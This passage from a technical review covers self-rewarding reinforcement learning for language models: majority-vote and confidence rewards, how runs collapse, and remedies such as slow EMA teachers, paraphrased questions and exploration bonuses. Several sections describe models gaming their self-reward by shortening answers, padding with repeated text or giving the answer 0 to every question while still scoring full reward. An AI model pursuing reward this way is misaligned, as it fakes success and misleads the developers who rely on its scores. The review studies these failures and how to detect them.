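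They conclude that every reward of this kind eventually fails. Their evidence is weakest for self-certainty, where training didn't collapse but didn't improve the model much either, however many responses they sampled. But in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that self-certainty training collapsed in every combination of model and subject they tried.

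The timing of collapse also depends on the problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on majority votes among its own answers to three sets of problems. When trained on 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 from past AIME contests, it did about as well as a copy trained on the correct answers. On the harder DAPO problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the final level reached by training on correct answers, and then collapsed. Training on MATH also ended in collapse if it continued beyond two passes through the problems. A larger model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B-Base, also stayed stable on MATH and collapsed on DAPO.

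### Each reward fails in its own way

He and colleagues tuned the settings for each reward separately and still found different failures:

| Reward | What earns a high score | How the run went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
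| Average log-probability | Likely tokens, on average | Repeated text |
| Low token entropy | Few plausible next tokens, on average | Repeated text |

Short responses score well on probability because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, a 100-token response has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, and a 50-token response about 1 in 70,000. The model can therefore raise its reward enormously by leaving out half of the reasoning.

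Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes the advantage of short responses but rewards padding. The 100-token response has an average log-probability of −0.22. If the model adds 400 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 0.999, the average rises to −0.05, although the answer is no better. He and colleagues suggest averaging to prevent short responses, but their run with average log-probabilities is one of the two that ended in repetition.

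Majority voting avoids both problems because it scores only the final answer. The model can still raise its reward by making its final answers more uniform.

### One answer to every question

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* wrote a few incoherent tokens and then the answer 1, whatever the problem was.

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on majority votes for science questions. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, when asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength, it correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the top speed of a wheel slowed by friction, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All its responses agreed, so they earned the full reward. At least on these two questions, the model could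 still do the science, but training had taught it to answer 0 anyway.

The convergence theorem in the previous section doesn't predict this. Under its assumptions, the model settles on its original majority answer to each problem, and 0 is unlikely to have been the most common answer to the sucrose question. But a vote only compares responses to the same problem, so a model gets full reward whether it has a separate fixed answer for each problem or one answer for all of them. When every step uses new problems, the single answer has an advantage because it gets full reward immediately on problems the model has never seen.

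Hwang and Hwang saw a small version of this when they trained a language model on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The questions shared one small set of trainable weights, and the model ended up choosing the same letter for most of them.

### Training on wrong answers can help

To see how training affects the answer to a single problem, He and colleagues trained their model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. They tracked the model's greedy answer, which it gives when it always picks the likeliest next token. In 22 of the 25 runs, this answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model grew more confident. It changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the two runs that improved, the highest-scoring of the eight sampled responses was usually right from early on, even when the greedy answer was still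 wrong.

Training on one problem rarely corrects the answer to that problem, but it can correct the answers to others. He et al. picked six problems on which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong, trained on each one alone, and tested the model on two problems outside the training set. Both test answers changed from wrong to right. But both problems had also improved in the earlier runs, so the model's confidence already favored the right answers. The experiment shows that training on wrong answers to one problem can correct the answer to another, but two hand-picked problems can't show how often this happens.

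A broader experiment used 32 problems, chosen with the answer key so that the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40 percent of the votes. After 100 steps, every label in training was wrong, but the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

Self-training can also make a model more accurate than its own original majority vote. On a set of contest problems, the majority answer among 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8 percent of the time. After majority-vote training on those problems, a single sample was right 68.1 percent of the time. If training had only moved the model toward its original majority answer on each problem, accuracy could not have passed 50.8 percent.

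### Why wrong votes can push in the right direction

Wilson and colleagues explain such gains by noting that each update sums the gradients from every problem in the batch and applies the sum to parameters that all the problems share. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, they found that a problem's own gradient caused less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output on its own problem, and it matters mainly if many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

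Their formula compares the update from the votes with the update from the answer key. Let $R$ be the part of the vote's update that points sideways, as a fraction of the length of the correct update. Then

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where $B$ is the number of problems in the batch and $\varepsilon$ the share with a wrong majority. The typical length of one problem's gradient is $s_g$ under the correct labels, and $s_e$ is the typical length of the sideways error from a wrong one. The average alignment between problems is $\rho_g$ for the correct gradients and $\rho_e$ for the errors, with 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

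Suppose that 30 percent of the majorities are wrong, that the two lengths are equal, and that $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to one of the values Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated, $R$ is 0.22 with a batch of 256 problems and 0.06 with 4,096. If the errors are as closely aligned with each other as the correct gradients are, $R$ is 0.35 with 256 problems and never falls below 0.30, however large the batch.

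Wilson and colleagues measured the gradients of five models from two families. The errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated to each other as those from a random reward. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the expected update from the votes pointed in the same direction as the update from the answer key, within the margin of error. They also deliberately corrupted correct rewards, and flipping 20 percent at random did not change the direction of the expected update. When they instead flipped 20 percent by a single rule, which punished the longest right responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, the update's cosine with the correct direction fell from 1 to 0.29. When the rule flipped about 31 percent, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

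They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own votes and tested it on hard MATH problems not used in training. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems at the start. After 20 steps, it was correct on 13 of the 66 (20 percent), while 7 percent would change by chance when the model answers again. Of the 68 problems that started with a correct majority answer, three changed to a wrong one.

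This is good evidence that wrong votes can be harmless for a while, but it covers only the early part of training. The runs lasted 26 steps, whereas most of the collapses above took hundreds. Even in that time, training on the answer key raised the accuracy of the majority answer on 500 problems from MATH from 74.7 to 84.5 percent, while training on votes raised it only to 77.2 percent. The small errors also added up over successive steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

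The main comparison also left out problems on which all 16 responses were right or all were wrong. Votes can still provide a training signal on these problems, even though the answer key provides none. When Wilson and colleagues included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, the sideways part of the update grew from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the correct update, but the expected direction stayed about the same.

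The formula also suggests how harmless errors could turn into a collapse. While wrong answers differ from problem to problem, their effects mostly cancel. Once a model starts answering 0 to many different questions, the wrong labels all reward answering 0, and a larger batch no longer cancels their effects. Wilson and colleagues did not follow a run to that point, so this link remains untested.

Models also differ in how many wrong labels they can tolerate. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the labels wrong, while Llama models did worse once half were wrong. On mathematics, the Llama model's training reward rose at almost the same rate regardless of how many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing the labels.

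Labels from a frozen model can keep training stable, but the model being trained may learn less from them. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues relabeled the current model's responses with the starting model's majority answers. These were right on 33 percent of problems, compared with 35 percent for the current model's votes. Despite the similar accuracy, the starting model's labels produced only 63 percent of the useful part of the update, compared with 98 percent for the current model's.

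### Small and easy sets of problems

Collapse is much less likely when the model trains on few distinct problems. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO, with 600 steps of 32 problems in every run. The runs with 32 or 128 distinct problems stayed stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the 32-problem run never collapsed and the 512-problem run always did.

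Every run had the same number of updates, so that can't explain the difference. The likely reason is that a small set of problems soon stops providing a training signal. With 32 problems, the model sees each one 600 times and soon gives the same answer to it every time. All the advantages are then zero, and the reward stops changing the model. With thousands of problems, the model keeps encountering ones on which its answers disagree, so the reward keeps reinforcing a habit that produces agreement on every problem.

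He and colleagues add that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. That difference is modest given that one run was stable and the other collapsed, so it supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

These results fit a common use of self-rewarding, in which developers train a model on the same questions it has to answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports a test of this on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, in which accuracy rose quickly, then leveled off without collapsing. For nearly every problem, the model ended up giving the same answer each time. This also limits the method, because once training stops changing the model, it can't correct the answers that are still wrong.

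Training only on easy problems has a similar effect. The same researchers trained on the easiest third of DAPO for three passes without a collapse, and accuracy was comparable to labeled training on the whole set. This worked whether they chose the easy problems with the answer key or by the size of the majority, which requires no key. The self-reward soon reached about 0.9, which left little for the model to gain by cheating. They caution that longer training could still end in collapse.

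### Signs that a run is going wrong

The most reliable sign of collapse is a gap between the self-reward and accuracy on problems kept out of training. A small labeled set is enough to detect it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, accuracy on 1 percent of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to tell when to stop training close to peak accuracy. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. When accuracy collapsed, the self-reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped, and developers can watch for those jumps without labels.

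When the reward stops rising, Rahman and colleagues recommend checking whether test scores have gone flat too, because if they have, further training is unlikely to help.

Entropy is harder to interpret. In He and colleagues' runs, it fell faster with majority votes than with the answer key, as one would expect from sharpening. But the collapsed DAPO model wrote nearly random tokens before its constant answer, so its token entropy was high. Entropy also rose sharply after step 15 in Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run. A majority vote rewards agreement on the final answer but doesn't constrain the text before it, so developers need to measure variation in each separately. Varied reasoning doesn't guarantee that training is going well, either. When trained on eight problems with correct labels, a Llama model kept more varied responses than the Qwen models but learned less that carried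 over to new problems.

Changes in response length can be an early sign of some failures, but whether responses get shorter or longer depends on the reward. They shrink when the reward is total probability and can fill up with repetition when it is an average over tokens. Length is little help in detecting failure in a majority-vote run, where a response can contain a full and correct derivation and still give 0 as its final answer.

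To check whether a model has started giving the same answer to every problem, developers can count its final answers across many unrelated problems, without an answer key. If the answers are numbers, the most common one should account for only a small share of them. A steep rise in that share suggests the model is repeating one answer. The vote can't detect this because it only compares answers to the same problem.

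### What the time of collapse says about a model

He et al. used how soon a model collapses to assess the starting model. Their measure, the *Model Collapse Step*, is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent during majority-vote training. They measured it for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, then trained the same models on the correct answers. The models that took longer to collapse gained more from training on the correct answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares how often a model solves a problem in one attempt and in 256.

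The test is useful because it can be quick. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. He et al. estimate that these runs used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full labeled training. Faster settings changed how many steps each model lasted but mostly kept the models in the same order.

They also say that the test needs no answer key, but they define it using reward accuracy, which compares each vote with the key. A developer without a key would have to use another signal, such as a jump in the self-reward, which might not predict the gains as well. Seven models are also a small sample. A later collapse doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model, because the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lasted longer than the 4-billion-parameter one.

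A model's earlier training seems to matter more than its size. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A Qwen model of the same size that had first been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept its reward accuracy above 80 percent throughout.

Before reinforcement learning, Rahman and colleagues trained some copies of Llama3.2-3B on full written reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems and others on only the final solutions to the same problems. With majority-vote rewards, the copies trained on the reasoning improved, and the others gained little or nothing. The gains were largest when the model had first been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. That extra training did not help on its own, since the copy that had it but was then trained on only final solutions still gained little from majority-vote rewards.

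## Does a slower teacher or a second version of the question prevent collapse?

A slower teacher and a second wording of the question can both postpone collapse, and the slower teacher has done so more reliably. But the successful runs were short, and neither remedy stops a model from settling on a wrong answer it already favors. A slower teacher mainly protects against a worse failure, in which the model gives the same answer to every question.

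*Co-rewarding*, by Zhang and colleagues, borrows both ideas from image encoders. It tests a second wording of the question (version I), a slower teacher (version II) and the two together (version III).

### A second wording of the question

Version I works like this:

1. Before training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each question with new words and a new setting but the same answer. "What is 48 − 12 × 3?" might become "A farmer has 48 eggs and sells 12 boxes of 3. How many are left?"
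2. The model in training answers each wording eight times. Suppose it answers the original with 108 five times, 12 twice and 84 once, and the egg question with 12 six times and 108 twice.
3. The majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. The two 12s from the original question earn a reward, and so do the two 108s from the egg question.
4. GRPO updates the model on both groups of responses.

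In this example, the exchange corrects the original question but pushes the egg question toward a wrong answer. A simplified calculation shows which answer prevails if there are only two possible answers, each wording has its own logit, and the groups are very large. The responses to each wording shift toward the other wording's majority answer, and the wording with the smaller majority is the first to have its majority answer change. From then on, training rewards the same answer for both wordings. If 60 percent of the responses to the original are 108 and 75 percent of those to the egg question are 12, then 12 prevails. If the percentages are swapped, 108 prevails and the model unlearns the right answer to the egg question.

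The method also needs a capable model to rewrite the questions. Qwen3-32B successfully rewrote 7,498 of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, while Qwen3-1.7B successfully rewrote 2,060. When Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set, it scored 81.2 percent on MATH500 with the larger model's questions and 78.2 percent with the smaller model's. Version I therefore gets some help from an outside model, although that model never supplies an answer.

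### A slower teacher

In version II, a teacher answers the original question eight times, and its majority answer becomes the label for the student's eight responses. The teacher starts as a copy of the student. Its weights $\xi$ are then updated as an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's weights $\theta$, as in BYOL, with $\xi\leftarrow\alpha\xi+(1-\alpha)\theta$. The coefficient $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during the run, so each step moves the teacher 1 percent of the way to the student at the start and 0.01 percent at the end. To save memory, the teacher also serves as the reference policy for the KL penalty. Because this reference is updated, the penalty weakens over time. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also uses an EMA copy as the reference for the penalty, but for nothing else.

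In version III, the teacher answers both wordings. Its majority answer to each one labels the student's responses to the other.

### How the three versions compare with an answer key

Zhang and colleagues trained several models on MATH and on DAPO-14k, the English part of the harder DAPO set. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B-Base, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | Answer key | Majority vote | Version I | Version II | Version III |
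|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | MATH500 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| MATH | AMC | 54.2 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 53.5 | 54.1 |
| MATH | AIME 2024 | 17.2 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| DAPO-14k | MATH500 | 86.6 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 81.6 |
| DAPO-14k | AMC | 61.8 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| DAPO-14k | AIME 2024 | 24.6 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 16.4 | 17.7 |

After training on MATH, the three versions came close to labeled training on two of these tests, but all three did worse than majority voting on AIME 2024. That test has only 30 problems, so the differences may be due to chance. After training on DAPO-14k, versions II and III did better than majority voting on every test in the table, but training with the answer key still did much better.

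Zhang and colleagues emphasize GSM8K, a school mathematics test, on which version II scored 94.0 percent after training on DAPO-14k, compared with 87.2 percent for labeled training. Scores on this test seem to depend heavily on how researchers run it. Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.7 percent in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation but 71.0 percent in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Some of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

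Co-rewarding also did worse than majority voting in several other settings. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH, version II lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 44.8 to 37.5 percent, while majority voting left it at 43.4. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained on a third set of problems, Open-RS, it scored 72.8 percent on MATH500 with version I and 76.0 percent with majority voting.

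A slow teacher also seems to help little when collapse is unlikely anyway. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 83 AMC problems and tested it on the same problems. It scored 48.6 percent with version II, which uses a slow teacher, and 50.9 percent with majority voting.

### What each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether paraphrases help only because they add training data. They pooled the two wordings and labeled each by majority vote over the model's answers to that wording. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 80.2 percent on MATH500, compared with 81.2 for version I and 79.8 for majority voting on the original questions alone. On GSM8K, the pooled questions reached 93.5 percent and version I reached 93.7, so nearly all of the gain over the original questions (89.8 percent) came from the extra data. They argue that exchanging labels matters more for stability, because training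 on more questions did not remove the tendency to collapse.

They also froze the teacher in version II, which was enough to keep training stable. For Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, about 25 percent of the frozen teacher's labels were correct at both the start and the end of training. Letting the teacher move made the labels steadily more accurate, while labels from majority voting improved briefly and then became almost entirely wrong. For Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-14k, freezing the teacher lowered the MATH500 score from 80.6 to 78.0 percent and the AMC score from 54.4 to 51.7.

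### A teacher with a quarter of the votes

In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute collapse to the lack of a stable target. They first tried larger groups of responses. Going from 16 to 64 responses per group raised a model's best MATH500 score from 75.2 to 79.2 percent but only delayed collapse.

They then added an EMA teacher, which they call a momentum model. The student and the teacher both vote on the label, whereas in version II of Co-rewarding only the teacher votes. By default, the student generates 24 responses to each question and the teacher generates 8, and the most common answer among all 32 becomes the label. The update trains the student only on its own responses.

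M-GRPO also discards responses with unusually low entropy. It drops every response with entropy below $Q_1-0.75\,(Q_3-Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of entropy in the group. With quartiles of 0.30 and 0.50, the cutoff is 0.15. Because the cutoff depends on the group, the filter removes a single overconfident response but does little if all the responses become confident together.

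Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on MATH with majority voting, peaked at 79.2 percent on MATH500 but fell to 47.5 percent by the end of the run. With the full M-GRPO method, it finished at 79.8 percent. The teacher alone may have reached 79.7 percent, based on a row in the results that appears to be mislabeled. If so, the filter added almost nothing on this test. M-GRPO's final score was barely higher than the majority-vote peak, so its main benefit was that developers no longer had to stop the run at the right moment.

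It is surprising that such a small share of the votes is enough, because the teacher can only change the label when the student is divided. If the student gives 108 in 17 of its 24 responses, for example, the other answers can get at most 15 votes, even with the teacher's help. But the questions that divide the student also matter most for training, because a student whose responses all agree gets no signal from GRPO.

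### When the teacher should move

The best speed for a teacher varies across experiments outside mathematics. *It Takes Two* (2026) trains a model to handle private information appropriately, using a teacher that receives feedback on the student's responses. Training became unstable when the current student served as teacher, and a fixed teacher became outdated. An EMA teacher that moved 0.1 percent of the way to the student at each update gave the best balance. At 0.01 percent, the teacher lagged too far behind. At 1 percent, some scores improved but training became less stable.

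*LoopRPT* (2026) reports the same ranking for models that can process a token repeatedly before predicting the next one. An EMA teacher did best, and a fixed teacher was stable but limited. Without a teacher, the model learned to stop early and its accuracy collapsed. But that run also had no KL penalty, so the missing teacher may not be the only cause.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a frozen teacher worked best for training a student to be as safe in other languages as the teacher already is in languages with plenty of training data. A teacher that moved 1 percent of the way toward the student at each update lost some general ability, and one that moved 5 percent caused a severe collapse in both safety and general ability. A frozen teacher probably suits this task because it already has the skill the student needs. In mathematics, developers want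 the student to become better than the teacher it started with.

### A frozen teacher can still cause mode collapse

Suppose a frozen teacher answers the arithmetic question with 108, 12 and 84, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and rewards each answer by its probability. If the student gives these answers with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, its expected reward is

$$0.40\,p_1+0.35\,p_2+0.25\,p_3$$

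A student that copies the teacher's probabilities scores 0.345, while one that always answers 108 scores 0.40, the maximum. Gradient ascent therefore moves all of the student's probability to 108, even though the teacher never gives it a probability above 0.40.

A KL penalty or an exploration bonus can limit the student's collapse. When the teacher is a fixed reference, the best policy answers 108 with a probability of 42 percent at $\beta=1$, 60 percent at $\beta=0.1$ and 99.4 percent at $\beta=0.01$.

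The next table gives the probability of 108 over several full rounds at $\beta=0.1$. In the last three columns, the student becomes the new reference after each round. The slow teacher's probabilities move a tenth of the way toward the student's after each round, which is simpler than averaging the weights of a network.

| Round | Frozen teacher, fixed reference | Frozen teacher | Slow teacher | Current student as teacher |
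|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 74% | 78% | 97% |
| 3 | 60% | 83% | 93% | >99.9% |
| 4 | 60% | 89% | 99% | >99.9% |
| 5 | 60% | 93% | 99.9% | >99.9% |

Freezing the teacher prevents drift because its standard can't change. A slow teacher limits drift and delays the feedback from the student's growing confidence. But only the fixed reference stops the narrowing, and the student trained with it still prefers the wrong answer.

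Majority labels speed up the narrowing. When the label is the majority vote of a large group of answers from the frozen teacher, 108 gets a reward of 1 instead of 0.40, and the other two answers get 0 instead of 0.35 and 0.25. At $\beta=0.1$, one full round then raises the probability of 108 above 99.9 percent, even with the fixed reference.

### Why a teacher helps anyway

The calculation covers one question, but the most damaging collapses affect all questions at once. A model that votes on its own answers can earn the full reward by answering 0 to everything. With a separate teacher, the student earns no reward for answering 0 until the teacher also answers 0. As long as the teacher still gives different answers to different questions, its labels push the student away from giving the same answer to all of them, even when many of the labels are wrong.

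A second wording of the question gives no such protection. If the model answers 0 to both the arithmetic question and the egg question, the majority answer to each confirms the majority answer to the other.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation of how such a habit takes hold. In Ding's model, each of $N$ questions has two possible answers and the logit

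$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to question $i$, all questions share $v$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared part. Training on a question changes its own $u_i$, but every question changes $v$. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, so a small shared bias has more time to grow. When three responses vote, the bias grows as long as the preferred answers have probabilities below about 79 percent. It grows by a factor of about

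$$\exp\!\left(\lambda^2N\ln\frac{F^*}{F}\right)$$

where $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$ is the initial pull toward a preferred answer with probability $p$, and $F^*\approx0.096$ is the largest possible pull. With $p=0.6$ and an illustrative $\lambda$ of 0.1, the bias grows 2.4 times with 128 questions and 35 times with 512. This fits the earlier finding that small sets of problems stayed stable and larger ones collapsed. Ding also trained a small Transformer on its own votes. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back.

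Rewording a question probably does little to remove a shared bias, because both wordings depend on the same $v$. A slow teacher helps more at first because it has less of the bias than the student. But it absorbs some of any bias the student keeps, so its protection depends on the student's bias shrinking before the teacher becomes equally biased.

### Were the runs long enough?

| Method | Training set | Questions per step | Steps | Passes | Result |
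|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, most stable settings (He and colleagues) | DAPO-17k | 64 | about 1,000 | about 4 | collapsed |
| Version I (Zhang and colleagues) | MATH | 128 | 170–220 | 3–4 | stable |
| Version I (Zhang and colleagues) | DAPO-14k | 128 | 300–330 | about 3 | collapsed |
| Version II (Zhang and colleagues) | DAPO-14k | 128 | 300–330 | about 3 | stable |
| Version I (Ye and colleagues) | MATH | 128 | about 590 | 10 | deteriorated |

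The stable Co-rewarding runs ended after fewer steps and fewer questions than He and colleagues' majority-vote run took to collapse. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate three times as high, however, so the two are hard to compare directly. A fairer comparison is with their own majority-vote runs, which collapsed on both MATH and DAPO-14k while version II stayed stable. This is good evidence that a slow teacher delays collapse, but three passes through the data are too few to show that it prevents collapse.

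The schedule also makes a long-term failure hard to detect. After 330 steps at the average coefficient, about 19 percent of the teacher's weights still come from the starting model. In the last quarter of the run, the teacher moves only about 5 percent of the way to the student, so the run provides little evidence about a teacher that keeps following the student for thousands of steps.

Version I failed a longer test by Ye and colleagues, who trained it on MATH for 10 passes with the same batch size and learning rate. The model drifted toward high-entropy, uncertain output. Even at the best checkpoints, version I's average over nine benchmarks was slightly below majority voting's for two of the three models. Zhang and colleagues suggested that version I collapsed on DAPO-14k because the paraphrases there were less varied. Run length is another possible reason, since those runs were about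 100 steps longer than the ones on MATH.

Ye and colleagues kept training stable over the same 10 passes without a second wording or a slow teacher. They still rewarded agreement but left the tokens of the final answer out of the update, so training changed only the reasoning before them. When they gave the answer tokens a quarter of the usual update, training could remain stable. At half it slowly deteriorated, and at three quarters it quickly collapsed.

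### Mistakes that both versions share

A second opinion only helps if it differs from the first. If the model works from left to right in both wordings, 108 wins both votes. *Self-Harmony* (2025) tries to make better use of the cases where the wordings disagree. As *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) describes it, the model rewrites the question itself, then labels both sets of responses with the answer $a$ that has the highest harmonic mean of its two frequencies:

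$$\frac{2\,p(a)\,p'(a)}{p(a)+p'(a)}$$

Suppose the answer 108 gets 70 percent of the responses to one wording and 15 percent to the other, while the answer 12 gets 25 and 45 percent. If the responses were pooled, 108 would win. The harmonic mean of the two shares is 0.25 for 108 and 0.32 for 12, so under that rule 12 wins because its support is steadier. In four comparisons, *Self-Harmony* found that this rule gave the right label 3 to 14 percentage points more often than majority voting. An answer with 60 percent of the responses to both wordings would still win, even if it were wrong.

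A slow teacher has the same weakness, since it starts as a copy of the student and initially picks the same wrong answers. Averaging old and new weights gives it no independent way to check them. The labels in version II did improve, probably because training on some questions corrected the answers to others, but the update rule doesn't guarantee this.

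## How much exploration or outside evidence does the loop need?

A self-rewarding model needs enough exploration to keep producing its less common answers, and enough outside evidence to show which answers are right. The minimum strength of exploration can be calculated in simple mathematical models. The amount of evidence needed depends on the kind of error. In one experiment, supplying known answers for 1 percent of prompts kept accuracy nearly stable, but correcting a single wrong answer that the model already favors can take far more evidence.

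Suppose a model answers "What is 48 − 12 × 3?" with 108 in most samples and with the right answer, 12, in a few. For training to correct it:

- The model has to keep giving 12 now and then.
- The judge has to prefer 12 to 108.
- The judge has to keep that preference while training changes the model.

*Exploration* here means anything developers add to the reward or loss to stop the model from settling on a few answers. It keeps 12 among the samples but doesn't favor it over 108. An answer key favors 12 by a fixed standard, but it can't bring back an answer the model has stopped giving.

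### When exploration prevents collapse

Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong exploration has to be for a single question with $n$ possible answers. They took the reward for agreement and added a smoothing term of strength $c$, which pulls every probability $p_i$ toward $1/n$. With $S=\sum_j p_j^2$ as before, the logits move at the rate

$$z_i'=p_i(p_i-S)+c\left(\frac1n-p_i\right)$$

Suppose the leading answer has probability $M$ and each of the others has the same smaller probability $y$. Subtracting another answer's rate from the leader's gives

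$$z_{\text{leader}}'-z_{\text{other}}'=(M-y)\left[\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)-c\right]$$

The leader pulls further ahead when the bracket is positive and falls back when it is negative. With ten possible answers, keeping a leader at 30 percent from pulling further ahead requires smoothing of at least $\tfrac{10}{9}\times0.3\times0.7=0.233$, and making it fall back requires more than that. The threshold is only 0.178 for a leader at 20 percent, and it rises to 0.267 at 40 percent. Preventing collapse therefore takes the least smoothing early, before any answer has much of a lead.

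A policy is *stable* if training returns to it after a small disturbance. Hwang and Hwang proved that the strength of the smoothing determines which policies are stable:

| Strength of smoothing | With ten answers | Stable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1/n$ | Below 0.10 | Only collapsed ones |
| Between the two boundaries | 0.10 to 0.278 | Collapsed ones and the even spread |
| Above $n/(4(n-1))$ | Above 0.278 | Only the even spread |

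Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on the leading answer's starting share. At $c=0.2$, a leader that starts below 23.5 percent falls back to 10 percent, and one that starts above 23.5 percent moves to 76.5 percent. At $c=0.05$, the leader settles at about 95 percent. "Collapsed" in this model therefore means one answer dominates, though others may still appear.

Smoothing has a high price here. When it prevents collapse, the policy ends at the even spread, which amounts to guessing at random.

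The boundaries also depend on the reward. With ten possible answers and groups of 16 samples, they are 0.0875 and 0.243 when the reward is agreement within the group, and 0.363 and 0.766 when it is a majority vote. With groups of 64, the majority-vote boundaries rise to 0.623 and 1.290, because an answer with a small lead is more likely to win a larger vote. A coefficient that works for one reward or group size may be far too weak for another.

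In the same model, raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the policy collapses but not whether it does. The usual KL penalty also looks too weak to prevent collapse. Zuo and colleagues' voting method uses a coefficient of 0.001, less than 1/300 of the lower boundary for votes. The comparison is rough because a KL penalty pulls the policy toward the starting model rather than toward an even spread. Still, it fits the finding that such penalties only delay collapse.

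Hwang and Hwang tested the boundaries with their language model and the 64 multiple-choice questions. They started from a collapsed model, rewarded agreement and slowly raised the smoothing. In all four runs, the model left its collapsed state when the smoothing was at or very close to the predicted 0.243. When they held the smoothing constant instead, the model left that state at somewhat lower values, possibly because the questions shared parameters.

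### Where the bonus enters the update

Another form of exploration is a bonus for rare answers. If an answer appears $N$ times in a group of $G$ samples, each of those samples gets a bonus of $-c_b \log(N/G)$, where $c_b$ is a coefficient that developers set. They can add the bonus before or after GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, and this choice greatly changes how large $c_b$ has to be.

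Suppose 15 of 16 samples give 108 and one gives 12. The vote gives each 108 a reward of 1 and the 12 a reward of 0. The bonus is $\log 16$ for the 12 and $\log(16/15)$ for each 108, a difference of $\log 15$, or 2.71. If the program adds the bonus before the division, 12 scores higher than 108 when

$$c_b>\frac{1}{\log(G-1)}=\frac{1}{\log 15}=0.37$$

The division then rescales both scores and leaves their order unchanged.

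If the program adds the bonus after the division, it has to overcome a much larger gap. Fifteen ones and a zero have a standard deviation of 0.24, so dividing by it stretches the vote's gap from 1 to 4.13 and leaves the bonus as it was. The 12 now gains only if $c_b$ exceeds 1.53. A policy that has not yet collapsed gives more varied groups, whose rewards have a larger standard deviation, so a smaller bonus is enough to protect it. These are the thresholds for questions with ten possible answers:

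| Group size | Bonus before the division | Bonus after it, to prevent collapse | Bonus after it, to undo collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 1.07 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.95 |

A bonus added after the division has to be about three times as large to prevent collapse. When the number of possible answers is unlimited, the factor is between 2.3 and 2.7. These values come from exact sums that assume one answer leads and all the others have equal shares.

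The predicted thresholds held up well on the multiple-choice questions. Hwang and Hwang tested both placements and all four group sizes, each with one coefficient 20 percent below the predicted threshold and another about 20 percent above it. All 16 runs below the threshold collapsed, and none of the 16 above it did.

### The price of keeping answers alive

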